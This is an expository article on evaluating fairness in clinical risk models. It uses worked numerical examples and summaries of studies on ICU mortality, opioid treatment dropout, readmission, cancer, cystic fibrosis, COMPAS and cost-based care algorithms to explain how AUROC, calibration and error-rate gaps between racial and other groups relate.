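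Accuracy doesn't show this because most patients survive. A model that flagged nobody would be right for 89% of the test stays. A model with a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 1% would be right for 91%. One with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 25%, roughly like the baseline, would be right for only 76%.

AUROC was still high after reweighting, so the low sensitivity doesn't mean that the ranking was damaged, and a lower threshold would recover many of the missed patients. The baseline's scores were too high. At the rough error rates above, it would flag 395 patients who died and 977 who survived, so only 29% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more would die. The reweighted scores may be closer to the true risks. Al Noman and colleagues point out that choosing between the versions requires a clinically meaningful threshold or an explicit statement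 of how much harm each kind of error does.

They also tested a version whose final layers they retrained on equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. It reduced the median false positive rate from about 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for the other insurance groups, while sensitivity stayed at about 0.8 or higher. They then examined this version's errors in all 30 combinations:

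| | Stays | Deaths | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 0.839 | 71% | 22% |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 0.837 | 68% | 15% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 0.862 | 78% | 23% |
| White men, other insurance | 817 | 64 | 0.862 | 73% | 19% |
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 0.946 | 94% | 12% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 0.774 | 40% | 19% |

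Sensitivity for all Black patients was 80.5%, which doesn't show the difference between the two groups of Black women. But the 40% sensitivity means the model correctly predicted two of five deaths, so one more correct prediction would have raised it to 60%. Half of the 30 combinations had five deaths or fewer.

The larger groups provide better evidence. Among white women, AUROC was almost identical for the two types of insurance, but the false positive rate was 7 percentage points higher with Medicare, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. White men show a similar but weaker pattern. In both cases, the group with more false positives also had a higher death rate, about 13% compared with 8%. Sensitivity was slightly higher in those groups too, though this could be due to chance. If the model generally gives higher scores to a group at higher risk, both the false positive rate and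 sensitivity should be higher in that group.

The false positive rate was 28% among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four combinations of gender and insurance of these patients. Each combination had 24 to 27 deaths, so variation between combined groups isn't limited to the very smallest groups.

### Dropping out of opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* provides the clearest example of similar AUROCs with different error rates. It uses 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019 to predict early dropout, which occurred in 54% of cases, and treatment lasting more than 180 days, which occurred in 39%. Gradient-boosted decision trees performed best of the four models, with an AUROC of 0.689 for early dropout and 0.684 for treatment beyond 180 days.

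The model predicted dropout with an AUROC of 0.673 among Black patients and 0.690 among white patients. At the selected threshold, it wrongly flagged 57% of the Black patients who didn't drop out and 30% of the white patients who didn't. It missed 21% of the Black patients who did drop out and 44% of the white patients who did.

The researchers describe this as overestimating Black patients' risk, which could lead to unnecessary monitoring and negative perceptions. But which group is worse off depends on what the clinic does with the flag. If a flag brings counselling or help with transport, white patients who are about to drop out are more likely to go without that help.

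The study's counts make it possible to compare these gaps with differences in how common each outcome was. The table shows the widest difference between groups for the boosted trees:

| | Gap in outcome rate | Gap in AUROC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out, by race | 7.1 points | 0.017 | 27 points |
| Dropping out, by ethnicity | 5.8 points | 0.019 | 15 points |
| Dropping out, by age | 4.3 points | 0.030 | 10 points |
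| Staying over 180 days, by age | 15.5 points | 0.019 | 33 points |
| Staying over 180 days, by race | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 15 points |
| Staying over 180 days, by ethnicity | 4.3 points | 0.002 | 8 points |

For both outcomes, the false positive gap grows with the gap in outcome rate. The AUROC gap is a poor guide to the false positive gap. For dropping out, the AUROC gap is largest between age groups, where the false positive gap is smallest, and smallest between races, where the false positive gap is largest. Men and women had almost the same outcome rates, and their error rates differed by less than 3 points. The same patients appear in all six comparisons, so they provide less evidence than six independent comparisons would.

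An experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence. When the researchers removed race from the inputs, AUROC for predicting dropout only fell from 0.689 to 0.688, but the false positive gap between Black and white patients fell from 27 to 16 points. For predicting who would stay in treatment, removing age lowered AUROC from 0.684 to 0.677 and cut the gap between patients over 55 and those aged 25 to 54 from 33 to 16 points. So models with nearly the same AUROC had different error gaps between groups, as in the earlier invented examples. The remaining gaps suggest that other inputs, such as employment or drug history, partly stand in for race and age.

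Reweighting worked better here than in the intensive care study. It gave more weight during training to combinations of race and outcome that were rarer than they would be if race and outcome were unrelated. For predictions of dropout, it reduced the racial gap in false positives to 3 points and lowered accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.5%.

It also raised the share of Black patients who dropped out without a flag from 21% to 39%, while lowering the share of white patients who did so from 44% to 40%. The near-equality came mostly from flagging fewer Black patients, which helps those who would have stayed anyway and harms those who needed support.

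Separate thresholds for each race reduced the false positive gap to about 1 point for the boosted trees, but the gap was still 20 points for a neural network. Another method, which limits the gap during training, reduced it to about 4 points but wrongly flagged about half of the patients in each group who didn't drop out.

The researchers repeated the analysis on data from 2020 to 2023. For dropout, the boosted trees' AUROC rose to 0.738, and the larger of the racial gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate fell from 27 to 15 points. For staying in treatment, the gap between age groups was still 47 points.

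### Models with small gaps on both measures

*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* also uses MIMIC-IV but finds little difference between groups. Its test set had 62,285 hospital admissions, 18% of which were followed by an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model in the fairness analysis had an AUROC of 0.689 and an AUPRC of 0.333. The threshold was 22.85%, again chosen with Youden's J.

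The readmission model performed fairly evenly across groups, with no gap in AUROC or false negative rate above 0.034. Its AUROC was 0.694 for Black patients and 0.689 for white patients, and it missed 39% of readmissions in both groups.

Asian patients had the lowest AUROC of any racial group, 0.683, but also the lowest false negative rate, 37.2%, so the group with the lowest AUROC was not the one with the highest proportion of patients missed. The differences between groups on both measures are small enough to be chance.

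Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, predicted death within 180 days so that clinicians could offer to talk with patients about their wishes for care. The test set had 43,274 patients, 11.1% of whom died, and overall AUROC was 0.76. Across the four racial categories they compared, AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.77, sensitivity from 70% to 72%, and the false positive rate from 28% to 32%.

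Before the analysis, Ganta and colleagues decided to accept between-group ratios from 0.80 to 1.25, and every comparison passed. The ratio between the false positive rates of Black and white patients was 0.87, which would have failed under a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11. They consider this gap acceptable because a false positive leads only to a conversation, while a missed patient could lose the chance to have one.

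The way the researchers built the data weakens the result. For patients who died, they used records from the 30 days before death to make the two outcomes easier to distinguish. In practice, the model would have to recognise patients up to six months before death, when the signs may be weaker and may differ more between groups.

### When one group's ranking is worse

Sometimes AUROC and error rates both show a gap. Colegate, Palipana and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness*, studied a model that predicts acute declines in lung function. The data covered 26,392 patients in a US registry, 1,172 of them Black, and the cutoff again came from Youden's J.

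Black patients had the lowest AUROC for predictions 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. At 6 months, sensitivity was 60.7% for Black patients and 62.8% for white patients, and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) was 61.5% and 65.3%. The model therefore had slightly higher rates of both kinds of error for Black patients, which a shift in scores can't explain. Using a separate cutoff for each group gave similar results, as expected when the model ranks Black patients less accurately.

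At 6 months, sensitivity was higher for patients of other races (67.2%) than for white patients, but specificity was lower (58.6%). A different threshold could reduce one type of error, missed cases or false positives, while increasing the other.

Colegate and colleagues suggest several reasons for the worse predictions for Black patients. The most common cystic fibrosis mutation, one of the model's inputs, was rarer among them. They also lived in areas with more roads, and probably more air pollution, and had fewer clinic visits per year. The researchers didn't test how much each factor contributes, but better data or new inputs seem more likely to help than a new threshold.

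### What separates the two kinds of result?

The threshold rule doesn't explain why some studies find large error gaps and others don't. CheXzero had large gaps and the readmission model had small ones, though both used thresholds chosen with Youden's J. The source of the data doesn't explain the difference either, since the intensive care and readmission studies used the same hospital's records. A high AUROC doesn't prevent gaps, because CheXzero's was above 0.9.

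Differences in outcome rates explain more. For three of the models based on health records, the results for Black and white patients were:

| | AUROC, Black and white | Patients missed, Black and white | Outcome rate, Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out of opioid treatment | 0.673 and 0.690 | 21% and 44% | 60% and 53% |
| Hospital readmission | 0.694 and 0.689 | 39% and 39% | about 18% in both |
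| Death within 180 days with cancer | 0.75 and 0.76 | 28% and 30% | 15% and 10% |

The two groups' nearly identical sensitivity, precision and AUROC suggest that their readmission rates were similar. That model's inputs included race, but if the rates were similar, there was little reason for it to score one group higher.

The cancer model shows that different outcome rates aren't enough to produce a gap. It probably had no gap because it couldn't easily distinguish the groups. Its most important inputs were blood tests, hospital admissions and heart rate, whereas the opioid models had race itself as an input. X-ray models can infer age and, less accurately, race from the image.

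How well a model ranks patients also matters. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width and the model is calibrated in both groups. If π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> are the outcome rates, the groups' scores differ by

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\ln\frac{\pi_A}{1-\pi_A}-\ln\frac{\pi_B}{1-\pi_B}}{\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}$$

standard deviations, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of Φ. The denominator is the distance between the average scores of patients with and without the outcome. In a weak model this distance is small, so even a modest difference in outcome rates moves many patients across the threshold.

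For dropping out of opioid treatment, the shift is about 0.42 standard deviations. White patients had a false positive rate of 30%, so a shift of this size predicts a rate of 46% for Black patients. The observed rate was 57%, so on these assumptions the difference in outcome rates accounts for about 16 points of the 27-point gap. The rest could come from scores that are too high for Black patients, or from differences that the simple model leaves out. With an AUROC of 0.90 and the same outcome rates, the predicted rate for Black patients would be only 36%.

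The same calculation for the cancer model predicts a false positive rate of 44% for Black patients, but the observed rate was 32%. The model's scores may therefore understate how much higher Black patients' risk of death was. If so, its error rates were similar partly because it was less well calibrated for one of the groups. Checking calibration by race could confirm this.

This explanation fits the opioid, readmission and cancer results, and it could account for part of the chest X-ray gaps. It doesn't fit the cystic fibrosis model, which ranked Black patients less accurately. Only the opioid study tested part of it directly, by removing race and age from the inputs. The other comparisons are between studies that also differ in patients, outcomes, methods and how they measured gaps.

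*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, classified the sources of bias that studies reported. Unrepresentative data made up 38% of them, algorithm design 21% and biased labels 19%. According to the review, these percentages show how often studies report each source, not how much of the difference in performance it causes.

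## When does an error gap show that the model is unfair?

An error gap alone doesn't show that a model is unfair. Even a model that estimates every patient's risk correctly will usually miss a larger share of sick patients in one group than in another if the groups differ in risk. But a gap can also arise because the model underestimates one group's risk, or because one group's records contain less information. The absence of a gap doesn't prove fairness either, because error rates depend on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong more often for one group.

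### A calibrated model with unequal errors

Suppose every patient has either a 10% or a 40% risk of a disease, and a model gives each patient exactly that risk as a score. In group A, half of the patients have each risk. In group B, 80% have the lower risk and 20% have the higher one. At a threshold of 20%, the model flags everyone with a 40% risk and nobody with a 10% risk. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

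| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 500, of whom 50 are sick | 800, of whom 80 are sick |
| Patients with a 40% risk | 500, of whom 200 are sick | 200, of whom 80 are sick |
| Prevalence | 25% | 16% |
| Sensitivity | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| Precision | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

In group A, a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.70. The same calculation for group B gives 0.43 + 0.50/2 = 0.68. The AUROCs are nearly equal, but the model misses 20% of sick patients in A and 50% in B.

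The model treats any two patients with the same risk alike. It misses more of group B's sick patients because that group has so many low-risk patients that they account for half of its cases.

To close the gap by raising sensitivity in group B to 80%, the hospital would have to flag 480 of the group's low-risk patients. This would find 48 more sick patients but add 432 false alarms, or nine for each extra case, whereas a 20% threshold allows at most four. The hospital could instead lower sensitivity in group A to 50%, but it would then miss 75 more sick patients, all with a risk score of 40%.

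### Why no risk score can meet every criterion

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Sick patients have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

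A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same prevalence.

A short calculation shows why. Let π be a group's prevalence, *y* the average score of its sick patients and *x* the average score of its healthy patients. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its prevalence, so π*y* + (1 − π)*x* = π, and therefore

$$x = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(1-y).$$

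If π differs between the groups, *x* and *y* can both be the same across groups only when prediction is perfect (*y* = 1 and *x* = 0). In the example, the average score of sick patients (*y*) is 34% in group A and 25% in group B, and the average score of healthy patients (*x*) is 22% in group A and 14% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly the same prevalence. This result applies to risk scores from any source, including a doctor's estimates. Equal prevalence makes the conditions compatible, but a useful score may still fail them. The simplest score that meets them gives everyone the same risk.

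Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for error rates at a threshold. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{sensitivity},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. If precision is the same in two groups but prevalence differs, sensitivity and the false positive rate can't both be the same, unless the model flags no healthy patients or no sick ones. For group A the formula gives 0.33 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and for group B it gives 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.14.

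Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can have unequal precision between groups at a threshold, because the flagged patients in one group may have higher risks than those in the other. Precision is equal in the example only because every flagged patient has the same risk.

Chouldechova's data came from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, and precision was roughly equal at the usual thresholds, so the error rates had to differ. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be better, for example by using different thresholds.

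Both theorems show that some gap is unavoidable, but neither justifies any particular gap, because a biased model can have a much larger one than a calibrated model would have on the same patients.

### Why the best possible predictor performs unequally

The theorems do not establish how a good model's performance should differ between groups. To address this, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied the best possible predictor in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. For each patient, this predictor gives the true share of people with the same inputs who have the outcome, so more training data could not improve it.

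Even the best predictor usually performs differently across groups. Patients with risks near 50% are harder to classify than those with risks near 0% or 100%, so average performance depends on how many of each a group contains. Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways groups can differ and found none in which the best predictor guarantees equal performance on every measure.

They describe these differences with causal diagrams. In some cases the inputs affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of heart disease. In others the disease affects the inputs, as pneumonia changes an X-ray. The table shows what holds for the best predictor that doesn't have group membership as an input:

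| | What differs between groups | Does a score guarantee the same risk in each group? | Are equal error rates guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The risk for patients with the same inputs | No | No |
| Label shift | Prevalence, but not how the disease affects the inputs | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | How the disease affects the inputs, but not prevalence | No | No |

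The other two cases guarantee neither property. One combines covariate shift with outcome shift, and the other combines label shift with presentation shift. If the predictor also has group membership as an input, a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group in all six cases, but none of them guarantees equal error rates any longer.

The example with two risk levels is a case of covariate shift. Group B has fewer high-risk patients, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups.

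Label shift shows most clearly how calibration and equal error rates can conflict. Pfohl and colleagues simulated each case with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. For label shift, they set prevalence at 50% in one group and 10% in the other. The single input followed a bell curve with mean 1 in sick people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1, in both groups. These settings imply an AUROC of 0.92 within each group, whether or not the predictor has group membership as an input. At the 50% threshold they used, the best predictor would have these results:

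| | Group with 50% prevalence | Group with 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Without group membership** | | |
| Sick people missed | 28% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| True risk at a score of 50% | 70% | 21% |
| **With group membership** | | |
| Sick people missed | 16% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| True risk at a score of 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding group membership to the model makes every score correct but creates a 38-point gap between the groups in missed cases. An auditor who compared only error rates would prefer the model without group membership, even though its scores are wrong for both groups.

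In the simulations, adding group membership generally improved predictions overall and within each group, except under covariate shift, where it provides no new information. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions. Adding group membership also made little difference when the other inputs already revealed it. This may apply to X-ray models, which can predict a patient's age and sex from the image.

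### Adjusting for the mix of patients

If groups differ in their mix of patients, a fairer comparison would adjust for that difference. Pfohl and colleagues do this by weighting the whole population to resemble one group, then comparing the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group.

In the two-risk example, an analyst would pool both groups and weight each patient by the probability that someone with the same inputs belongs to group B. That probability is 800/1,300 for low-risk patients and 200/700 for high-risk patients. The weighted population has the same mix of low- and high-risk patients as group B. The model's sensitivity in it is 50%, the same as in group B, so the difference in patient mix accounts for the whole gap.

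Now suppose that group B patients with a score of 10% actually have a 20% risk. Sensitivity then falls to 33% in group B but is 38% in the weighted population. A difference of 5 percentage points remains, so the mix of scores doesn't fully explain the model's performance in group B. This difference understates the problem because the weighted population includes group B's own patients.

The right variable to adjust for depends on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, adjusting for the inputs accounts for the gap as long as the model either doesn't use group membership as an input or is the best possible predictor. Under label shift, adjusting for the outcome accounts for the gap, but only if the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Adjusting for the risk score tests whether the same score means the same risk in each group, which is useful even when the causes are unknown.

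Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on California census data, comparing six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The other task was to predict which of about 729,000 people on lower incomes had public health insurance. Among Asian people, 29% had it, compared with 51% of Black people.

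In the income task, the inputs explained more of the performance differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. In the public insurance task, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The same kind of gap therefore had different explanations in two tasks from the same survey. The data aren't clinical and their true causal structure is unknown, so the results show only that the method can distinguish such cases.

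The method can also miss a bad model. Under covariate shift, a model that doesn't have group membership as an input is equally accurate for similar patients in both groups. It therefore passes when an analyst adjusts for the inputs, even if it is very inaccurate. If most of the patients it predicts poorly belong to one group, that group still bears most of the harm.

Explaining a gap doesn't make it fair. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the severity of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. But a criminal record may partly reflect unequal policing, and adjusting for it removes that inequality from the comparison. Adjusting for a patient's medical history can likewise remove the effects of unequal care.

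### A gap that prevalence doesn't explain

Some error gaps run opposite to what calibration would produce. Chouldechova notes that when precision is equal, the group with higher prevalence will generally have more false positives and fewer missed cases. If a model instead misses more cases in that group, prevalence alone is unlikely to be the reason.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found such a pattern among 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in southern California. Within three years, the cancer returned in 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 9.5% of white patients. At a threshold of 5%, a model without race or ethnicity as an input missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients (95% confidence interval 6.0% to 18.6%) and 3.1% among white patients (0.8% to 6.2%). The false positive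 rates were almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.1%.

The results suggest that the model underestimated some Hispanic patients' risk, as would happen under outcome shift. It also ranked Hispanic patients somewhat less accurately than white patients, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.76. The model was worst calibrated for Black patients, tending to overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, but its AUROC was highest for them, at 0.79.

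Khor and colleagues then added race and ethnicity to the model, allowing their effect to vary with the cancer's stage:

| | Missed recurrences, without and with race | False positive rate, without and with race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% and 7.9% | 69.1% and 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% and 7.0% | 65.0% and 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% and 9.2% | 70.0% and 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% and 1.6% | 64.4% and 81.9% |

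Overall AUROC stayed at 0.75, and calibration improved for Black patients. The corrected model missed fewer recurrences in each minority group but more among white patients, and the widest gap in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit, which weighs cases found against false alarms, rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell slightly for white and Black patients. The original model's calibration is a better reason to suspect bias than its error gap, but this correction wasn't clearly better for everyone.

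### Does the cause matter to a missed patient?

One could object that focusing on the causes of an error gap neglects the harm to patients. In the example with two risk levels, the model misses half of the sick patients in group B and a fifth of those in group A. The patients it misses may go untreated even though the scores are calibrated.

Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing supports this view. If everyone a tool labels high-risk receives a longer sentence, then among people who didn't reoffend, the average sentences of two groups differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Likewise, if treatment gives a sick patient two extra years of life, the average gain among sick patients is 1.6 years in group A and 1.0 in group B, whatever the cause of the error gap.

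The harm is real, but equalising the error rates may not reduce it. If a 20% threshold correctly reflects the harms of unnecessary treatment, flagging hundreds of group B patients with a 10% risk would make the group worse off on average. If missed cases are worse than the threshold implies, the threshold is too high for both groups, because a patient with a 10% risk deserves the same treatment in either group. Lowering it to 10% would eliminate the gap by flagging everyone in the example.

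The objection is stronger when one group's risk is harder to predict. Petersen and colleagues point out that such groups tend to receive less extreme scores, so a programme that selects patients with the highest predicted risk is likely to include fewer of their members.

Suppose half the patients in each of two groups have a 10% risk of disease and half have a 40% risk, but only a blood test can distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. Doctors order the test for everyone in one group and nobody in the other. In the untested group, the best available score for every patient is the average risk, 25%. At a threshold of 30%, the model flags 80% of sick patients in the tested group and none in the untested group.

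The two groups have the same prevalence, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both. No model could do better with the same inputs, but the result is still unfair to the group that did not get the blood test. Comparing error rates would reveal the problem, as would comparing the AUROC within each group, which is 0.70 in the tested group and 0.50 in the untested group. Ordering the blood test for both groups would fix it.

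An error gap is a good reason to look for a cause even when the model is calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues caution that their analysis assumes that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, that the recorded outcomes are unbiased, and that the patients are representative. Where those assumptions fail, a gap may understate the unfairness or not appear at all.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

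AUROC, AUPRC, calibration and error rates all compare a model's scores with recorded outcomes. All of them can be misleading if there is label bias, meaning that the records are wrong more often, or in a different way, in one group than in another.

Take two groups in which half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk. In group A, doctors diagnose everyone who is sick. In group B, they test only patients who appear to be at high risk, so the 50 sick patients per 1,000 who appear to be at low risk never receive a diagnosis. A separate model for each group would learn risks of 10% and 40% in group A, and 0% and 40% in group B. At a threshold of 20%, the results would be:

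| | Group A | Group B, from the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 37.5% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The model misses the same share of sick patients in both groups, but doctors have also failed to diagnose the ones it misses in group B. Those patients appear in the records as healthy. According to the records, the model is therefore perfectly calibrated in both groups and works better for group B.

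Unrepresentative data can have a similar effect. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, while sick people had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. A predictor that fitted these data perfectly would give someone with a true risk of 50% a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Its scores would still look calibrated on any test set collected in the same way.

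### Health cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known clinical example of label bias comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's health costs for the coming year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

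The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in its extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider whether those above the 55th would benefit. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

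The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the outcome it was designed to predict, because its scores were roughly calibrated by race. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated Black patients' need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm was biased even though it didn't use race as an input.

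To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome. The table shows results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

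| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients with high costs and many conditions reasonably well, but the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The choice of outcome affected who would receive help more than one might expect from the differences in predictive performance.

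The company that made the algorithm confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the predicted outcome to a combination of health and cost reduced that number by 84%, to 7,758.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the original model, because cost is easy to measure and reliably reflects how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they had separate measures of health, such as diagnoses and blood tests. Those measures may also be biased, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances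 to be diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true disparity would be even larger.

### Can bias make a model look better?

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) investigated a model that performed better for Black patients than for white patients. Researchers often expect unequal care and scarce data to lower performance in minority groups. The model predicted which patients would still be filling opioid prescriptions months after surgery. The data covered 24,040 patients in Michigan, of whom 1,175 were Black. On later surgeries held out for testing, AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients (p = 0.004).

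A second model, for patients who hadn't recently used opioids before surgery, showed a similar difference. Its AUROC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for white patients, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

Ladhania and colleagues suspected that upstream bias, which enters the data before model training, had inflated the results for Black patients. AUROC is higher when a group contains many patients at very high or very low risk, because they are easy to rank. If poverty or unequal care makes some members of a group much sicker while others stay healthy, the group's AUROC can rise.

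The effect can occur even when the scores are correct. In group A of the first example, half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk, and AUROC is 0.70. If the risks were 5% and 45% instead, prevalence would still be 25%, but AUROC would rise to 0.77, solely because the patients' risks would be further apart.

Black patients in the Michigan data did vary more in their predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage. To test whether such differences explained the gap, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test set with one or two similar white patients, then recalculated AUROC without retraining the model:

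| White patients in the comparison | AUROC for white patients | Gap from Black patients' AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| One match per Black patient | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Two matches per Black patient | 0.89 | 0.04 |

After matching, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that differences in patients' characteristics are enough to explain much of it. That conclusion is too strong, because matching removed only about a third to a half of the gap. Matching also discarded most of the white patients, which made it harder to detect a significant gap. With one-to-one matching, the confidence interval for white patients' AUROC ran from 0.83 to 0.94, so it included both their value before matching, 0.86, and the Black patients' value, 0.93.

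The evidence that bias caused those differences is weaker still. Matching can show that patients' characteristics contribute to a gap, but not why the characteristics differ. The study had no individual measures of access to care and didn't check whether the recorded outcome was equally accurate for both groups. That outcome was based on filled prescriptions, so it depended on doctors' willingness to prescribe opioids as well as patients' use of them. Earlier research found that Black patients were less likely to receive opioids for pain. Ladhania and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with upstream bias but don't prove it.

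## How can a results table with AUROC, AUPRC and a fairness gap mislead?

Studies that compare clinical models often list each model's AUROC, AUPRC and fairness gap in a table. A model with high AUROC and AUPRC and a small gap can still be a poor choice, because the gap may be small only because the model misses nearly all the sick patients in every group. A large gap can also mislead, since it may arise only because some groups have very few sick patients.

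### Gaps at different thresholds

In the shifted-score example, the model scores everyone in group B 0.5 too low. Its error rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sick missed in A | Sick missed in B | Sensitivity gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16% | 9 points | 19 points |
| 1.0 | 31% | 50% | 19 points | 9 points |
| 3.0 | 93% | 98% | 4 points | 0.1 points |

The model's scores are the same in every row, so its AUROC and AUPRC are too. If three papers each tested this model at a different one of these thresholds, it would look fairest in the paper that used 3.0, where it misses almost every sick patient. Whether it looks fairer at 0 or at 1.0 depends on which error rate the papers compare between groups. An equalized odds gap, defined as the larger of the two error rate gaps, would be 19 points at both thresholds.

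Many studies use a threshold of 50% because software applies it by default. For a rare condition, this can make the gap small because the model misses almost every sick patient in both groups. Suppose 1% of patients are sick, and a developer converts the example's scores to probabilities that are correct for group A. A probability of 50% then corresponds to a score of 3.8, where the model misses 99.0% of sick patients in A and 99.8% in B, a gap of less than one point. At a threshold of 1%, it misses 23% in A and 40% in B, a gap of 17 points. The reweighted intensive care model failed in a similar way despite its high AUROC.

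The same numerical threshold can also mean different things in different rows. In the retinal imaging benchmark by Restrepo and colleagues, some rows are simple classifiers trained with weights that make the sick and healthy groups count equally. If such a classifier fits well, a score of 50% corresponds to a true risk equal to the prevalence in its training data, which might be 10%. Other rows are language models that answer yes or no about an image, so nobody set a threshold for them.

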